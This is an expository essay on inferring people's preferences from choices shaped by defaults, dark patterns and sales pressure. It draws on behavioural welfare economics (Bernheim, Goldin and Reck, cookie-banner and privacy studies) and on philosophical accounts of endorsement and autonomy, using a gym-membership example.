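Preferences can be partly recovered from choices made under influence. If researchers know how people choose both with and without a push, they can estimate the preferences of the people it didn't sway. For the people it did sway, the same data usually give only upper and lower limits, and narrowing those limits requires further assumptions.

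Economists treat this question as a problem about frames. A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that affects what people choose but not which option they prefer. A default, the order of a list or a hidden decline button can be a frame. Influence that changes what people prefer is not a frame.

### Ranking options only when choices agree

People often choose differently when the same options are framed differently. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), proposed a cautious way to handle such conflicts. Roughly, x counts as better than y for someone only if she never chooses y when x is available.

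Suppose a subscriber would cancel on a page with one clear cancel button but would keep her plan if cancelling took six clicks. She chooses each option over the other once, so the rule ranks neither higher. If she would cancel on both pages, the rule counts cancelling as better for her. When the options have prices, conflicting choices can still give a range for what something is worth to a person. If someone values an object at $3 under one frame and $5 under another, the rule implies that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

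Bernheim and Rangel show that no other rule that always respects people's choices can settle more comparisons. But because the rule respects every choice, a persuader can easily defeat it. Any design that changes a person's choice makes her preference ambiguous, even if the design is a trick and she would choose the same thing on every honest page. To learn more, an observer needs a reason to ignore some choices.

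### Discarding choices that people misunderstood

In 2016 Bernheim proposed leaving out choices that rest on a misunderstanding and inferring preferences from the rest. Economists often define a mistake instead as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. This is circular if they also infer those preferences from the choices that were not mistakes.

Bernheim's definition of a mistake avoids this circularity because it depends on what the person understood. A choice is a mistake if she misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information she had, and would choose differently in a setting where she understood them. In his example, Norma looks into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. Later she misremembers the pears as bananas, which she likes better than apples, and picks the yellow box. Her choice was a mistake if she would pick the red box after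 another look.

An observer can test for misunderstandings by asking Norma factual questions, such as what she thinks is in each box. Her later remarks can also help. If she says "I thought there were bananas in this one," she is describing an error, whereas "I wish I had picked the red box" might only mean that she has changed her mind.

This standard works well for deception but less well for pressure. In the identity-theft experiment, an observer can discard the acceptances of people who did not realise they had enrolled. But a subscriber who gives up on cancelling after six clicks may understand that she is keeping her plan. Her choice then stays in the data, and her preference remains ambiguous because she would choose differently on a simpler page.

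A conflict between two choices also doesn't prove that either was a mistake. Bernheim criticises a well-known study of sales tax for assuming that it does. Shoppers bought less when price labels included the tax, and the researchers treated choices made under labels that left it out as mistakes. But a survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim suggests that the labels might instead have changed which considerations shoppers had in mind.

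His approach can also show whether a push helps someone. He imagines Norman, who knows little about finance and saves nothing for retirement. Adverts showing happy retirees on cruise ships would lead him to save 10% of his income, though they would teach him nothing. After working through the decision with a neutral adviser, he would save 8%, and he would choose 10% over nothing if those were his only options. His choices with the adviser are the evidence that the adverts make him better off.

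Even education can change behaviour without improving decisions. Bernheim, Ambuehl and Lusardi asked people to value pairs of equivalent investments that were described differently. One might be described as paying $24 in 15 days, and the other as $10 growing by 6% a day for 15 days. A lesson on compound interest improved people's knowledge and moved their valuations of investments with the more complicated description in the right direction overall. But it did not improve their decisions on the whole, because their behaviour responded to the lesson's motivational rhetoric and not to its substance.

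### What choices against the push reveal

Companies usually see how each person chooses under only one frame, so they can't tell who would have chosen differently under another. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to estimate some preferences anyway.

They imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% share their data. When the company shares it unless they opt out, 65% do. The method needs four assumptions:

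- The default affects what customers choose, but not whether they prefer to share. (If people choose hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season is not a frame, because it changes what they want.)
- Chance, or something equally unrelated to customers' choices, determines which default each of them sees.
- Customers who would make the same choice under both defaults prefer what they choose. These are the consistent choosers.
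- The default never pushes anyone the wrong way. In other words, nobody shares her data only when sharing is not the default.

Someone who shares her data under opt-in has gone against the default, so by the last assumption she would also share under opt-out. That makes her a consistent chooser who prefers sharing. By the same reasoning, someone who refuses under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in, and prefers not to share.

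Choices that follow the default are ambiguous. A customer who shares under opt-out may want to share or may have left the setting alone, so only choices against the default identify consistent choosers.

Because chance made the two groups alike, their results can be added together. Consistent sharers make up 40% of customers and consistent refusers 35%, so 75% are consistent and the other 25% follow whichever default they see. Among the consistent choosers, 40 in 75, or about 53%, prefer sharing. In general, the share of consistent choosers who prefer an option is

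Y(0) ÷ (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

where Y(0) is the share of people who choose it under the frame that discourages it, and Y(1) the share who choose it under the frame that encourages it.

If some people react against the default, the formula wrongly counts them as consistent, with half preferring each option. This moves the result towards 50%. In the example, at least 53% of the truly consistent customers would then prefer sharing.

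### What the swayed customers might want

The 25% of customers who follow the default might all prefer sharing, or none might, so between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer it. The lower limit comes entirely from the opt-in group and the upper limit from the opt-out group. A company that has only pushed people toward its product can therefore estimate the largest number who might want it, but not the smallest.

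These limits depend heavily on assuming that the default pushes everyone the same way. Without that assumption, the share who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 5% to 100% under Goldin and Reck's formulas. Even if most people choose one option under both defaults, most could prefer the other.

It is tempting to assume that swayed customers want the same things as consistent ones. Goldin and Reck show exactly how this can go wrong:

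share of everyone who prefers the option = share of consistent choosers who prefer it − (covariance ÷ share of people who are consistent)

The covariance is positive if people who prefer the option are more likely than others to be consistent, and negative if they are less likely. If it is zero, 53% of all customers prefer sharing. But if only a fifth of the swayed customers prefer sharing, the figure for all customers is 45%, even though most consistent choosers prefer it.

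Preferences are likely to covary with susceptibility to defaults. People with strong feelings about their privacy are more likely to bother to change a setting. If opponents of sharing feel strongly while its supporters hardly mind, most customers who leave the default alone will be supporters. Education or experience could also affect both what people want and how easily a default sways them.

One could also deny that swayed customers have a preference to recover. Bernheim doubts that people have complete rankings of their options, and thinks they often form a judgment only when they have to choose. The analysis would then end with Goldin and Reck's formula, because only the consistent choosers would have relevant preferences. This is plausible for someone who has never thought about cookies, but less so for a subscriber who set out to cancel and gave up on the fourth page.

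### Narrowing the limits

Goldin and Reck apply their method to a large American health care and insurance company that changed its pension plan in 1998. Before the change, 49.1% of new employees enrolled. Afterwards, the company enrolled new employees unless they opted out, and 85.9% remained enrolled. The formula implies that 63.2% of employees were consistent and that 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

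They estimated the preferences of the swayed employees in two ways. In the first, they assumed that swayed and consistent employees of the same pay band, age group, sex and race had the same preferences on average. In the second, they assumed that, within each of these groups, employees ignored the default only when enough was at stake for them.

| | Swayed employees who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
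|---|---|---|
| No further assumption | 0% to 100% | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Similar employees want the same | 71% | 75% |
| Only the stakes matter | 56% | 69% |

Both approaches suggest that most employees wanted to enrol, but that a smaller share of swayed employees did than of consistent ones. Young, low-paid employees mostly preferred not to enrol. They may have been giving in to a temptation to spend now, a mistake that they would make under both defaults and that the method could not detect. But groups less keen to enrol also contained more people who left within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions, which suggests that the estimates reflect sensible reasons and not only temptation.

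Another way to learn what swayed people prefer is to change how easily the frame sways them without changing their preferences. Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument. Examples include simpler forms, more time to decide and a less prominent default.

Suppose the company simplifies its privacy settings, and sharing rises from 40% to 45% under opt-in and falls from 65% to 50% under opt-out. Now 95% of customers are consistent, up from 75%. Of the 20% who became consistent, a quarter prefer sharing. Overall, between 45% and 50% of customers prefer it. The original 53% was correct for the customers who were consistent before the change, but it would have led the company to conclude wrongly that most customers prefer sharing.

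Goldin and Reck suggest that time pressure could also serve as an instrument. But in experiments by Bogliacino and colleagues, hurried participants went against their stated values more often, even on the plain screen. If hurrying makes people choose carelessly under either frame, some of them will choose the same option under both without preferring it.

### How many people wanted the identity-theft plan?

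The table applies Goldin and Reck's formulas to the acceptance rates from Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, which were 11.3% on the plain screen, 25.8% on the mild screens and 41.9% on the aggressive ones. Luguri and Strahilevitz did not use this method.

| | Plain and mild screens | Plain and aggressive screens |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent choosers | 85.5% | 69.4% |
| Consistent choosers who want the plan | 13.3% | 16.3% |
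| Everyone who wants the plan | 11.3% to 25.8% | 11.3% to 41.9% |
| The same, if pressure puts some people off | 0% to 37.2% | 0% to 53.2% |

The upper limit is lower with the mild screens because people who refuse a mild push have shown that they don't want the plan, even if an aggressive push would have worn them down. Sampling error adds a few percentage points of uncertainty to each limit.

The share of consistent choosers who want the plan is the figure most likely to mislead. It is higher for the aggressive screens only because those screens swayed more of the people who would otherwise have refused, which removed them from the consistent group. If the screens had swayed all of these people, the share would have been 100%. A company could use this to make its product look popular, so the limits for the whole population are safer to report.

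The limits also imply that, if everyone who accepts on the mild screens would accept on the aggressive ones too, between 27% and 62% of the people who accepted on the aggressive screens wanted the plan. At least 38% of them therefore accepted it without wanting it.

Several of the assumptions may fail here. The acceptance rates leave out people who quit partway through the dark patterns. If most of those who quit did not want the plan, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Counting everyone who quit as having refused lowers the upper limits to about 37% for the aggressive screens and 25% for the mild ones.

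Some people who would have accepted the plan on the plain screen may also have refused it because they resented the pressure. The last row of the table allows for any number of such people. It is then possible that nobody wanted the plan, but the upper limit of 37.2% for the mild screens still implies that most people did not want it.

The lower limit of 11.3% is the least reliable figure, because the plain screen probably inflated demand. Anyone who accepted there only because of the supposed enrolment or the free trial would probably have accepted on the other screens too, so the method would count a repeated mistake as a preference. If half of the acceptances on the plain screen were such mistakes, the lower limit would fall below 6%. The upper limit would still hold, because it depends on the people who refused.

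### Who ends up in the data

Influence can also give a company a misleading view of its customers by changing who agrees to share data. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024) asked 5,028 Facebook users for the lowest price at which they would share information such as their posts, likes and lists of friends. A lottery gave people a reason to answer honestly. The researchers randomly varied the default and whether the first list of prices ran from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100.

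Making sharing the default lowered people's valuations of their data by 22% compared with an opt-in default. The cheaper price list lowered them by 37% compared with the more expensive one. In a 2023 draft, Lin and Strulov-Shlain describe a "frame-neutral" valuation, the one people would give without any frame, but they acknowledge that neither the researcher nor the person can observe it.

People who put a low value on their data were, on average, younger, poorer, less educated and more likely to click on Facebook adverts. People with these characteristics also tended to respond more to the frames. A company that chooses whichever design collects the most data may therefore over-represent people who were already more willing to share, and might then attribute their habits to its customers in general.

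Companies may be able to correct some of this bias while giving up very little data. Lin and Strulov-Shlain estimate that a company should move away from the design that collects the most data if it values a 10% reduction in bias more than a 0.36% increase in volume. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept, so the exact figures may not apply to real companies. Selection bias also shrinks as the share of people who agree approaches 100%, and it disappears when everyone agrees.

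These results suggest what sign the covariance might have when companies ask for data. If people who are happy to share are also easier to sway, the swayed customers in Goldin and Reck's example are more likely than the consistent ones to prefer sharing. The true proportion who prefer sharing would then be between 53% and 65%. In the pension data the swayed employees seemed less keen than the others, so a correction from one setting could be wrong in another.

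Another result in the 2023 draft may count against the assumption that a frame pushes everyone the same way. The low-price list reduced valuations on average but raised the share of people who gave extreme answers, such as refusing to share at any price, from 15.5% to 21.2%. Lin and Strulov-Shlain suggest that the low prices caused a backlash. Alternatively, some people whose price was above $50 may have found it simplest to refuse outright.

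### Removing the push may not change the answer

Even when a company has used dark patterns to get consent for cookies, the small files that websites use to remember and track visitors, it seems that most people would have agreed to a fair request.

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had 563 Americans install a browser extension that showed its own cookie banners and, where possible, passed their choices on to the websites. Participants visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. On each new site, the extension showed one of six banners at random. The balanced banner had buttons for accepting all cookies, rejecting all but the essential ones, or opening the settings. Other banners moved the accept or reject option into the settings, or changed the order or colour of the buttons.

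The table shows approximate results for the week of ordinary browsing, calculated by adding each design's estimated effect to the rates for the balanced banner. A few people chose particular kinds of cookie instead.

| | Balanced banner | "Reject all" hidden | "Accept all" hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted all cookies | 61% | 66% | 18% |
| Rejected all cookies | 14% | 5% | 23% |
| Closed the banner | 22% | 24% | 52% |

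On the assigned websites, 65% accepted all cookies with the balanced banner. Changing the order or colour of the buttons raised acceptance by less than four percentage points.

Hiding the reject button is clearly manipulative and removed about two-thirds of the rejections, but most people who accepted on that banner would also have accepted on the balanced one. Assuming it put nobody off accepting, only about 8% of the acceptances depended on hiding the button. The equivalent figure for the aggressive identity-theft screens is 73%. How manipulative a design looks is therefore a poor guide to how much it weakens an acceptance as evidence, which also depends on how many people would have accepted anyway.

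However, a company that hid the reject button would badly misjudge the people who objected. Only about 5% of choices were rejections, and even the balanced banner understated how many people wanted to reject. In the researchers' survey, 52.2% of participants thought closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. The researchers used these beliefs to reinterpret the closed banners, and estimated that people intended to accept 62% of the time and to reject 30% of the time. This applies Bernheim's idea of checking what people understood, though some people who closed a banner may only have wanted to get rid of it.

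The experiment also shows that consistent choosers can be misleading. A researcher who saw only the two banners with a hidden button, and counted everything except accepting all cookies as a refusal, would have used Goldin and Reck's formula to estimate that about 35% of consistent choosers preferred to accept all cookies. When both buttons were equally easy to press, 61% of people accepted. Many people seem content to accept cookies but unwilling to open a settings page to do so, and the formula leaves them out. The limits for the whole population, 18% to 66%, include the 61%, but they are too wide to show whether most people would accept.

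Farronato and colleagues estimate that the best banner would show every option and treat closing it as acceptance. A single browser-wide setting would be better by about $3.70 per user per week, mainly because it would save people the time they spend on banners.

These estimates assume that choices on the balanced banner reflect people's preferences, but they may not. Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the study at the FTC, asked whether the acceptance rate was too high compared with surveys in which people say they worry about privacy. She also asked whether people accepted because they feared that rejecting would make websites less convenient. People may also accept a fair banner out of habit, having learned from hundreds of manipulative ones that accepting is quickest. Past persuasion would then still affect their choices on the fair banner, and comparing banners for a week would not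 reveal it.

The participants may also have been unusually relaxed about privacy, since they had agreed to install software that recorded their browsing. In a revised version of the paper, Lin (2026) reports a follow-up survey in which their attitudes to privacy were similar to those of a separate American sample and a European sample. This is reassuring, but people who join paid research panels may differ from those who don't.

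People accepted cookies more often on websites they knew, and less often on adult, political and government sites, where they might have more reason to be careful. This is some evidence that they were not clicking at random. Even so, accepting all cookies does not show that someone approves of every use of them. Among the few people who chose cookies by category, 83% allowed those that remember preferences and make websites work, while only 7% allowed those that select and deliver adverts. These people may care more about privacy than most, but an "accept all" button would have recorded them as agreeing to both uses.

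## If persuasion creates the preference, does later approval count?

Later approval can be evidence of what a person values even when persuasion created the preference. This evidence is strongest when she still approves after hearing the case against her choice and learning how the persuasion worked, but it is weak if she would have been just as happy with the opposite choice.

Suppose Colin goes with a friend to a gym's open day, with no plans to join. A salesman shows him round, tells him he has the build of a rower, and offers to waive the joining fee if he signs that afternoon. Colin signs a twelve-month contract. Six months later he rows twice a week and says he is glad he joined.

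Goldin and Reck's method is not much help here, because it assumes that the sales pitch left Colin's preferences unchanged. If he had no view about gym membership before the pitch, there is no earlier preference to recover. An observer can still ask Colin what he thinks now, but the pitch may have shaped his answer too.

### Do people have preferences before anyone asks?

People's preferences can depend on how someone asks about them. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered pairs of bets such as these:

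- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Each chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets had an expected payoff of nine chips. When the gamblers had to choose, they picked each bet about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% reversed their preference by asking more for the long shot.

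Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people used different methods for the two tasks. To set a price, they started with the amount they could win and adjusted it downwards, but not by enough. When choosing, they paid more attention to the chances of winning and losing.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings. They designed experiments around 13 possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. To their surprise, the reversals persisted.

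Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences when asked for them, rather than simply reporting ones they already had. The casino bets are a favourable case for this view, because people with little reason to prefer either bet might easily switch between them. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have discovered what they really preferred, or they may have learned to give consistent answers because inconsistent ones cost them money.

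*Values and preferences*, a review article, argues that whether people construct their preferences depends on what "construct" means. If it means only that context affects preferences, people always construct them. But a preference can shift a little with context and still be clear. For example, we wouldn't need a sales pitch to establish that Colin prefers a cheap membership to an expensive one at the same gym.

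Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, accepts that people construct many of their preferences. He imagines worrying about money, enjoying a good wine and being irritated by a mosquito bite all at once, with no overall sense of how well he is doing. He weighs these feelings against each other only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights may depend on what he happens to notice. Colin may similarly have cared about his health, savings and free evenings without ever weighing them against each other until the salesman made him do so beside a rowing machine.

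### Better off, as judged by themselves

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Waiving a fee goes beyond a nudge, but the same test can apply to Colin. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, distinguishes three cases:

- Some people have a clear preference beforehand, and the nudge helps them act on it. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages.
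- Some people have a self-control problem that they acknowledge. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't, until graphic pictures on cigarette packets lead him to quit.
- Some people prefer whatever the nudge leads them to choose. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If she had started in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one.

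(Sunstein says only that Mary is enrolled automatically; the employer is added here for clarity.) Colin could fit any of these descriptions. He might have been meaning for years to join a gym, or he might have kept breaking his resolutions to exercise. Or he might be like Mary, and would have been just as content if he had walked out and spent the money on something else.

Sunstein was replying to the economist Robert Sugden, who had accused him and Thaler of switching between two meanings of "as judged by themselves" (*Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, 2016): what people would choose with full information, perfect attention and complete self-control, and what people actually acknowledge wanting. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who thanked him because they had been struggling to stop eating. Those guests had plainly judged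 for themselves, but Sugden doubted that such cases were common.

He imagined asking Jane, who is overweight, why she chooses cake over fruit. She might admit that she can't resist it. But she might just as easily say that she has no wish to live to be very old, that expert advice keeps changing, or that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives. An expert may think some of these reasons are poor, but Jane would not be admitting to a mistake by giving them.

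Sunstein tested this by asking about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, replied that this was a very low threshold. The question also opened with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. Sugden preferred to look at how many people use tools that restrain them. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week.

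That is roughly 0.1% of users a week, or 6% a year if no one used the button twice. This figure probably understates how many gamblers have trouble with self-control, since those who do may also fail to press the button. It is still better evidence than the survey, because people who press the button give something up.

### Why the test cannot choose the context

The dispute matters most for people like Mary, whose judgment depends on what happened to them. Sunstein's other example is Thomas, who is unsure whether to have a risky operation. If his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, he agrees and is content. If the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it, he refuses and is content.

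Sugden objects that if someone's judgment depends on context, it cannot determine which context they should choose in. He also questions whether Thomas would stay content. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that emphasises the risks and wish he had decided differently. Sunstein's example assumes that people's judgments settle once they have chosen, but nothing guarantees this. Colin, for example, might be glad of his membership while talking to a trainer but regret it while looking at his bank statement.

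Sunstein had already accepted that several outcomes might pass the test in such cases. He answered that the test still rules some out. If a cafeteria steers a customer towards salad and she dislikes it, the nudge has failed by her standards. To choose between the remaining outcomes, he suggested investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people typically pick when they have to make an active choice.

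This is a good defence of the test as a way to detect bad results. If Colin hated the gym, that would count heavily against the pitch. But the further steps depend less on his own judgment. Someone has to decide what welfare consists of, and knowing that most informed people would join a gym doesn't show that Colin should have. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the criterion doesn't settle some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think welfare might settle these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the possible lives can be compared.

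### Is there a purified preference underneath?

One way to avoid this problem would be to work out what Colin would have chosen without errors in his reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this "preference purification". They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists try to correct the faults and discover what the inner agent wants, but they haven't explained how this agent would form consistent preferences.

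They illustrate the difficulty with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Already having a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. If gym memberships are like mugs, Colin may value his more highly now simply because he has it.

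Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, an ordinary man who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all available information. He knows how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much healthier the fruit would be. If these facts don't determine which is better for him, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is in front. A perfectly rational version of Colin might likewise join after one conversation and decline after another.

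The argument shows that removing errors may leave no single preference, but it doesn't show that this always happens. Infante and colleagues accept that it is a mistake to pay more than necessary for identical electricity. If the gym sold Colin an expensive contract when a cheaper one offered the same things, being glad about rowing would not make the expensive one a good choice.

Bernheim's approach is less vulnerable to this critique than most, because it discards only choices that rest on a misunderstanding. If Colin understood what the gym offered and decided that fitness mattered more than free evenings, Bernheim would not overrule him. He also does not assume that people have a true preference behind their choices. He calls such preferences fictions if taken literally, and accepts that even people's judgments of what they care about for its own sake may vary with context.

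Bernheim defended behavioural welfare economics against Sugden in 2021. According to Sugden's reply that year, Bernheim argued that his method needs no inner rational agent because it corrects only errors of fact or logic. Sugden accepted that leaving conflicting choices unranked involves no inner agent, but maintained that identifying misunderstandings still means reconstructing how someone would have reasoned without them.

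Their disagreement is clearest over Bernheim's compound-interest experiment. If people don't understand compounding, he trusts their valuations more when the description gives the final payout than when it gives an interest rate. Sugden objects that a payout and a rate of return describe the same cash flow, as two languages might, and that neither description is more correct. Bernheim replies that what matters to investors is how much they pay and receive. He seems right, because people can spend a payout but not an interest rate.

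Sugden's broader point is harder to answer. He thinks people's sense of what matters to them may vary with context as much as their choices do. If Colin cares more about fitness at the gym and more about money at home, correcting his factual errors won't settle whether joining was good for him. Bernheim's method would then leave that question open. This is better than inventing a true preference for Colin, but it doesn't help us interpret his approval.

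Bernheim also gives a reason to be careful with that approval. In another of his examples, Norma says at a party that she would be happier drinking wine but chooses soda because she has to drive home. Her answer about happiness leaves out the drive, which matters to her choice. When Colin says he is glad, he may similarly be thinking of how he feels after rowing and forgetting the cost. Asking whether he would join again at the same price would make him consider it.

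On the other hand, Colin now knows much more about the gym than he did at the open day, including how rowing feels on a wet day in February. Bernheim trusts people's judgments about how to achieve their ends more when they are familiar with the consequences. That is a reason to trust Colin's later opinion more than his earlier one, even if the salesman influenced both.

### When a choice changes the person who judges it

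Experience can also change the standards by which someone judges a choice. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a man who values a life without children and expects to go on valuing it unless he adopts. The government nudges him to adopt, he forms a strong bond with the child, and he is now glad of the nudge. The nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, as Pettigrew interprets it, because the test relies on the man's judgment afterwards. Yet the government persuaded him to do something he didn't want to do, and adopting the child changed what he wanted.

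The philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls the underlying argument "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. It works well for someone deciding whether to leave a warm sofa and go for a run, but badly in an example that Pettigrew adapts from Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around age 40. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad that she didn't wait, but her later gladness is a poor reason not to wait.

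One remedy is to require approval both before and after, though Pettigrew thinks this has a problem too. The requirement would exclude too much if it applied to every kind of influence. A teenager who hates the idea of learning the piano may be grateful at 30 that her parents insisted on lessons. Colin would have refused membership on the morning of the open day, when he didn't yet know what rowing was like.

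Pettigrew also distinguishes being glad of a choice from being glad that someone influenced it. A person who wants to make her own decisions, mistakes included, might be pleased with the result of a nudge and still object to the nudge. Colin could think that joining was one of his better decisions and that the salesman should not have flattered him. Asking him only "Are you glad you joined?" would not reveal his objection to the flattery.

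### Four accounts of endorsement

Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell whether a desire is really a person's own. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that people care about which of their desires lead them to act, as well as about getting what they want. He compared two drug addicts. One craves the drug but wishes he didn't act on the craving. The other is happy with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thought that only the second addict takes the drug of his own free will.

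By this standard, Colin endorses his membership if he wants to exercise and also wants that desire to move him to act, unlike a member who keeps going only because a trainer makes him feel guilty. But Frankfurt later argued that how someone came to have such an attitude doesn't affect whether he acts freely, and a skilled persuader can create the attitude along with the desire. A salesman who convinces Colin that he is "the sort of person who looks after himself" gives him both a wish to exercise and a reason to approve of that wish.

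Alfred Mele's 1995 example of Ann and Beth shows why the origins of a person's values might matter. Ann is a hard-working philosopher who developed her values over many years. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, and their dean wants her to be more productive. He has brainwashers secretly replace her values with ones like Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, when she reflects on her values, wholeheartedly approves of them. Mele argues that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and control her own values.

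Beth's approval is almost no evidence of what she valued before, since the brainwashers would have produced it whatever her old values were. Colin's approval is better evidence. The salesman used flattery and a deadline, but Colin could have ignored the flattery and gone home, and he has since had six months to change his mind.

In a theory first published in 1991, John Christman proposes, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free from influences that prevent her from thinking clearly about herself. Suppose the salesman tells everyone they have the build of a rower, and the gym waives the joining fee every day. If Colin would have walked out on discovering this, his desire fails Christman's original test.

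That seems too strict if he now loves rowing. Christman later asked whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting, in a variety of conditions, on how it came about. Colin might pass this test if he is annoyed with the salesman but not with his own enthusiasm. The later version allows someone to approve of a choice without approving of the influence behind it. It also partly answers Sugden, because it doesn't rely on what someone thinks in a single context. But Beth may still pass, because her new values may lead her to welcome the brainwashing whenever she reflects on it. To exclude her, Christman has to show that something has distorted her reflection.

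Jon Elster raised a different problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, meaning that people come to want only what they can have, without deciding to and without anyone needing to manipulate them. People can also come to like something they can't get rid of. If Colin's contract has no exit, liking the gym is more comfortable than resenting it for twelve months.

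Adaptive preferences show that people can sincerely approve of something for a poor reason even when nobody persuaded them, so the absence of persuasion doesn't make approval trustworthy. Elster thought it mattered whether the person was free to do otherwise. If Colin can leave without losing anything and still wants to stay, the lack of an exit doesn't explain his wish. Elster also suggested that people who have merely adapted tend to change back when their options change, whereas the effects of learning usually last.

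None of these theories was designed to measure preferences, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, adds that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for theories of autonomy. These theories are still useful to an observer because each identifies something that "I'm glad I joined" leaves out.

### How the same influence can produce approval

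Persuasion can continue after the sale. Suppose a gym talks 1,000 people into joining, and half of them would endorse the choice if they understood it fully. Without any further influence, 90% of that half say they are glad they joined, and so do 30% of the others, perhaps because they don't want to admit to wasting money. Of the 600 members who say they are glad, 450, or 75%, would then endorse the choice if they understood it fully.

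The gym now sends weekly messages that praise members' progress and never mention the cost. The share who are glad rises to 95% among those who would endorse the choice and 76% among those who would not.

| | No messages | Weekly messages |
|---|---|---|
| Would endorse, and say they are glad | 450 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Would not endorse, but say they are glad | 150 of 500 | 380 of 500 |
| All members who say they are glad | 60% | 86% |
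| Share of glad members who would endorse | 75% | 56% |

The satisfaction survey results look much better, but each approving answer is weaker evidence. At 56%, an approving answer is only slightly more informative than knowing that the person joined.

The calculation also assumes that there is a fact about who would endorse the choice. For members like Mary, whose opinion depends on how someone explains the choice to them, there may be no such fact, and a more accurate survey would not solve that problem.

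### Why influenced approval cannot simply be ignored

Some approval should count even when influence helped to produce it. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who likes to talk on his phone while driving until a series of vivid warnings changes his mind. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings produced his approval of them, but that is hardly a reason to dismiss his approval.

Sunstein also cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother after torture has broken him. If all later approval counted, Winston's love would be a success for the state. But rejecting all approval that others have influenced would treat Jonathan's opinion as no better than Winston's, and would discard most of what people learn from teachers, doctors and friends, including the taste for Jane Austen that Hayek defended.

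These kinds of influence differ partly in what they depend on. The warnings worked because Jonathan already wanted to stay alive, and he can check whether phones cause crashes. If he found that they don't, he could change his mind again. Winston's torturers would have succeeded whatever he cared about, and they destroyed his ability to reconsider. Good teaching usually leaves people better able to criticise what they have learned, including the teaching itself. A student can get a literary education and still find Austen dull after reading her carefully.

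Much commercial persuasion falls between these cases. The gym tour gave Colin useful information, but the false deadline left him less time to think about it. His later approval could depend on either the information or the time pressure.

### What evidence would separate the cases?

An observer would need to know more than whether Colin is glad. Different explanations of his approval would lead the observer to expect different things about his past and about what he would do if his circumstances changed.

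| Why Colin might be glad | What an observer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| He had wanted to exercise for years | Evidence from before the open day, such as a lapsed membership elsewhere |
| He found out that he enjoys rowing | He would look for another place to row if the gym closed |
| The contract gives him no way out | His enthusiasm falls once he can leave for free |
| The gym keeps encouraging him | His enthusiasm fades when the messages stop |
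| He would be content with any choice | Similar people who never heard the pitch are just as glad that they didn't join |

No single result would be decisive. Colin might cancel in the thirteenth month because he has moved house, or continue because he has forgotten about the payment. Genuine enthusiasm can also fade without encouragement, for example when someone tries to learn a language alone.

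Telling Colin how the pitch worked would be a stronger test, but the explanation could become another attempt to persuade him. A consumer campaigner might describe the false deadline as a trick, and the gym's manager might call it a friendly push. The observer can have different people hear each description, or have Colin hear both, without deciding which one is neutral. If members like him approve after hearing either description, their approval doesn't depend on the gym's account. If their answers change with the description they heard, their approval is weak evidence of what they would endorse.

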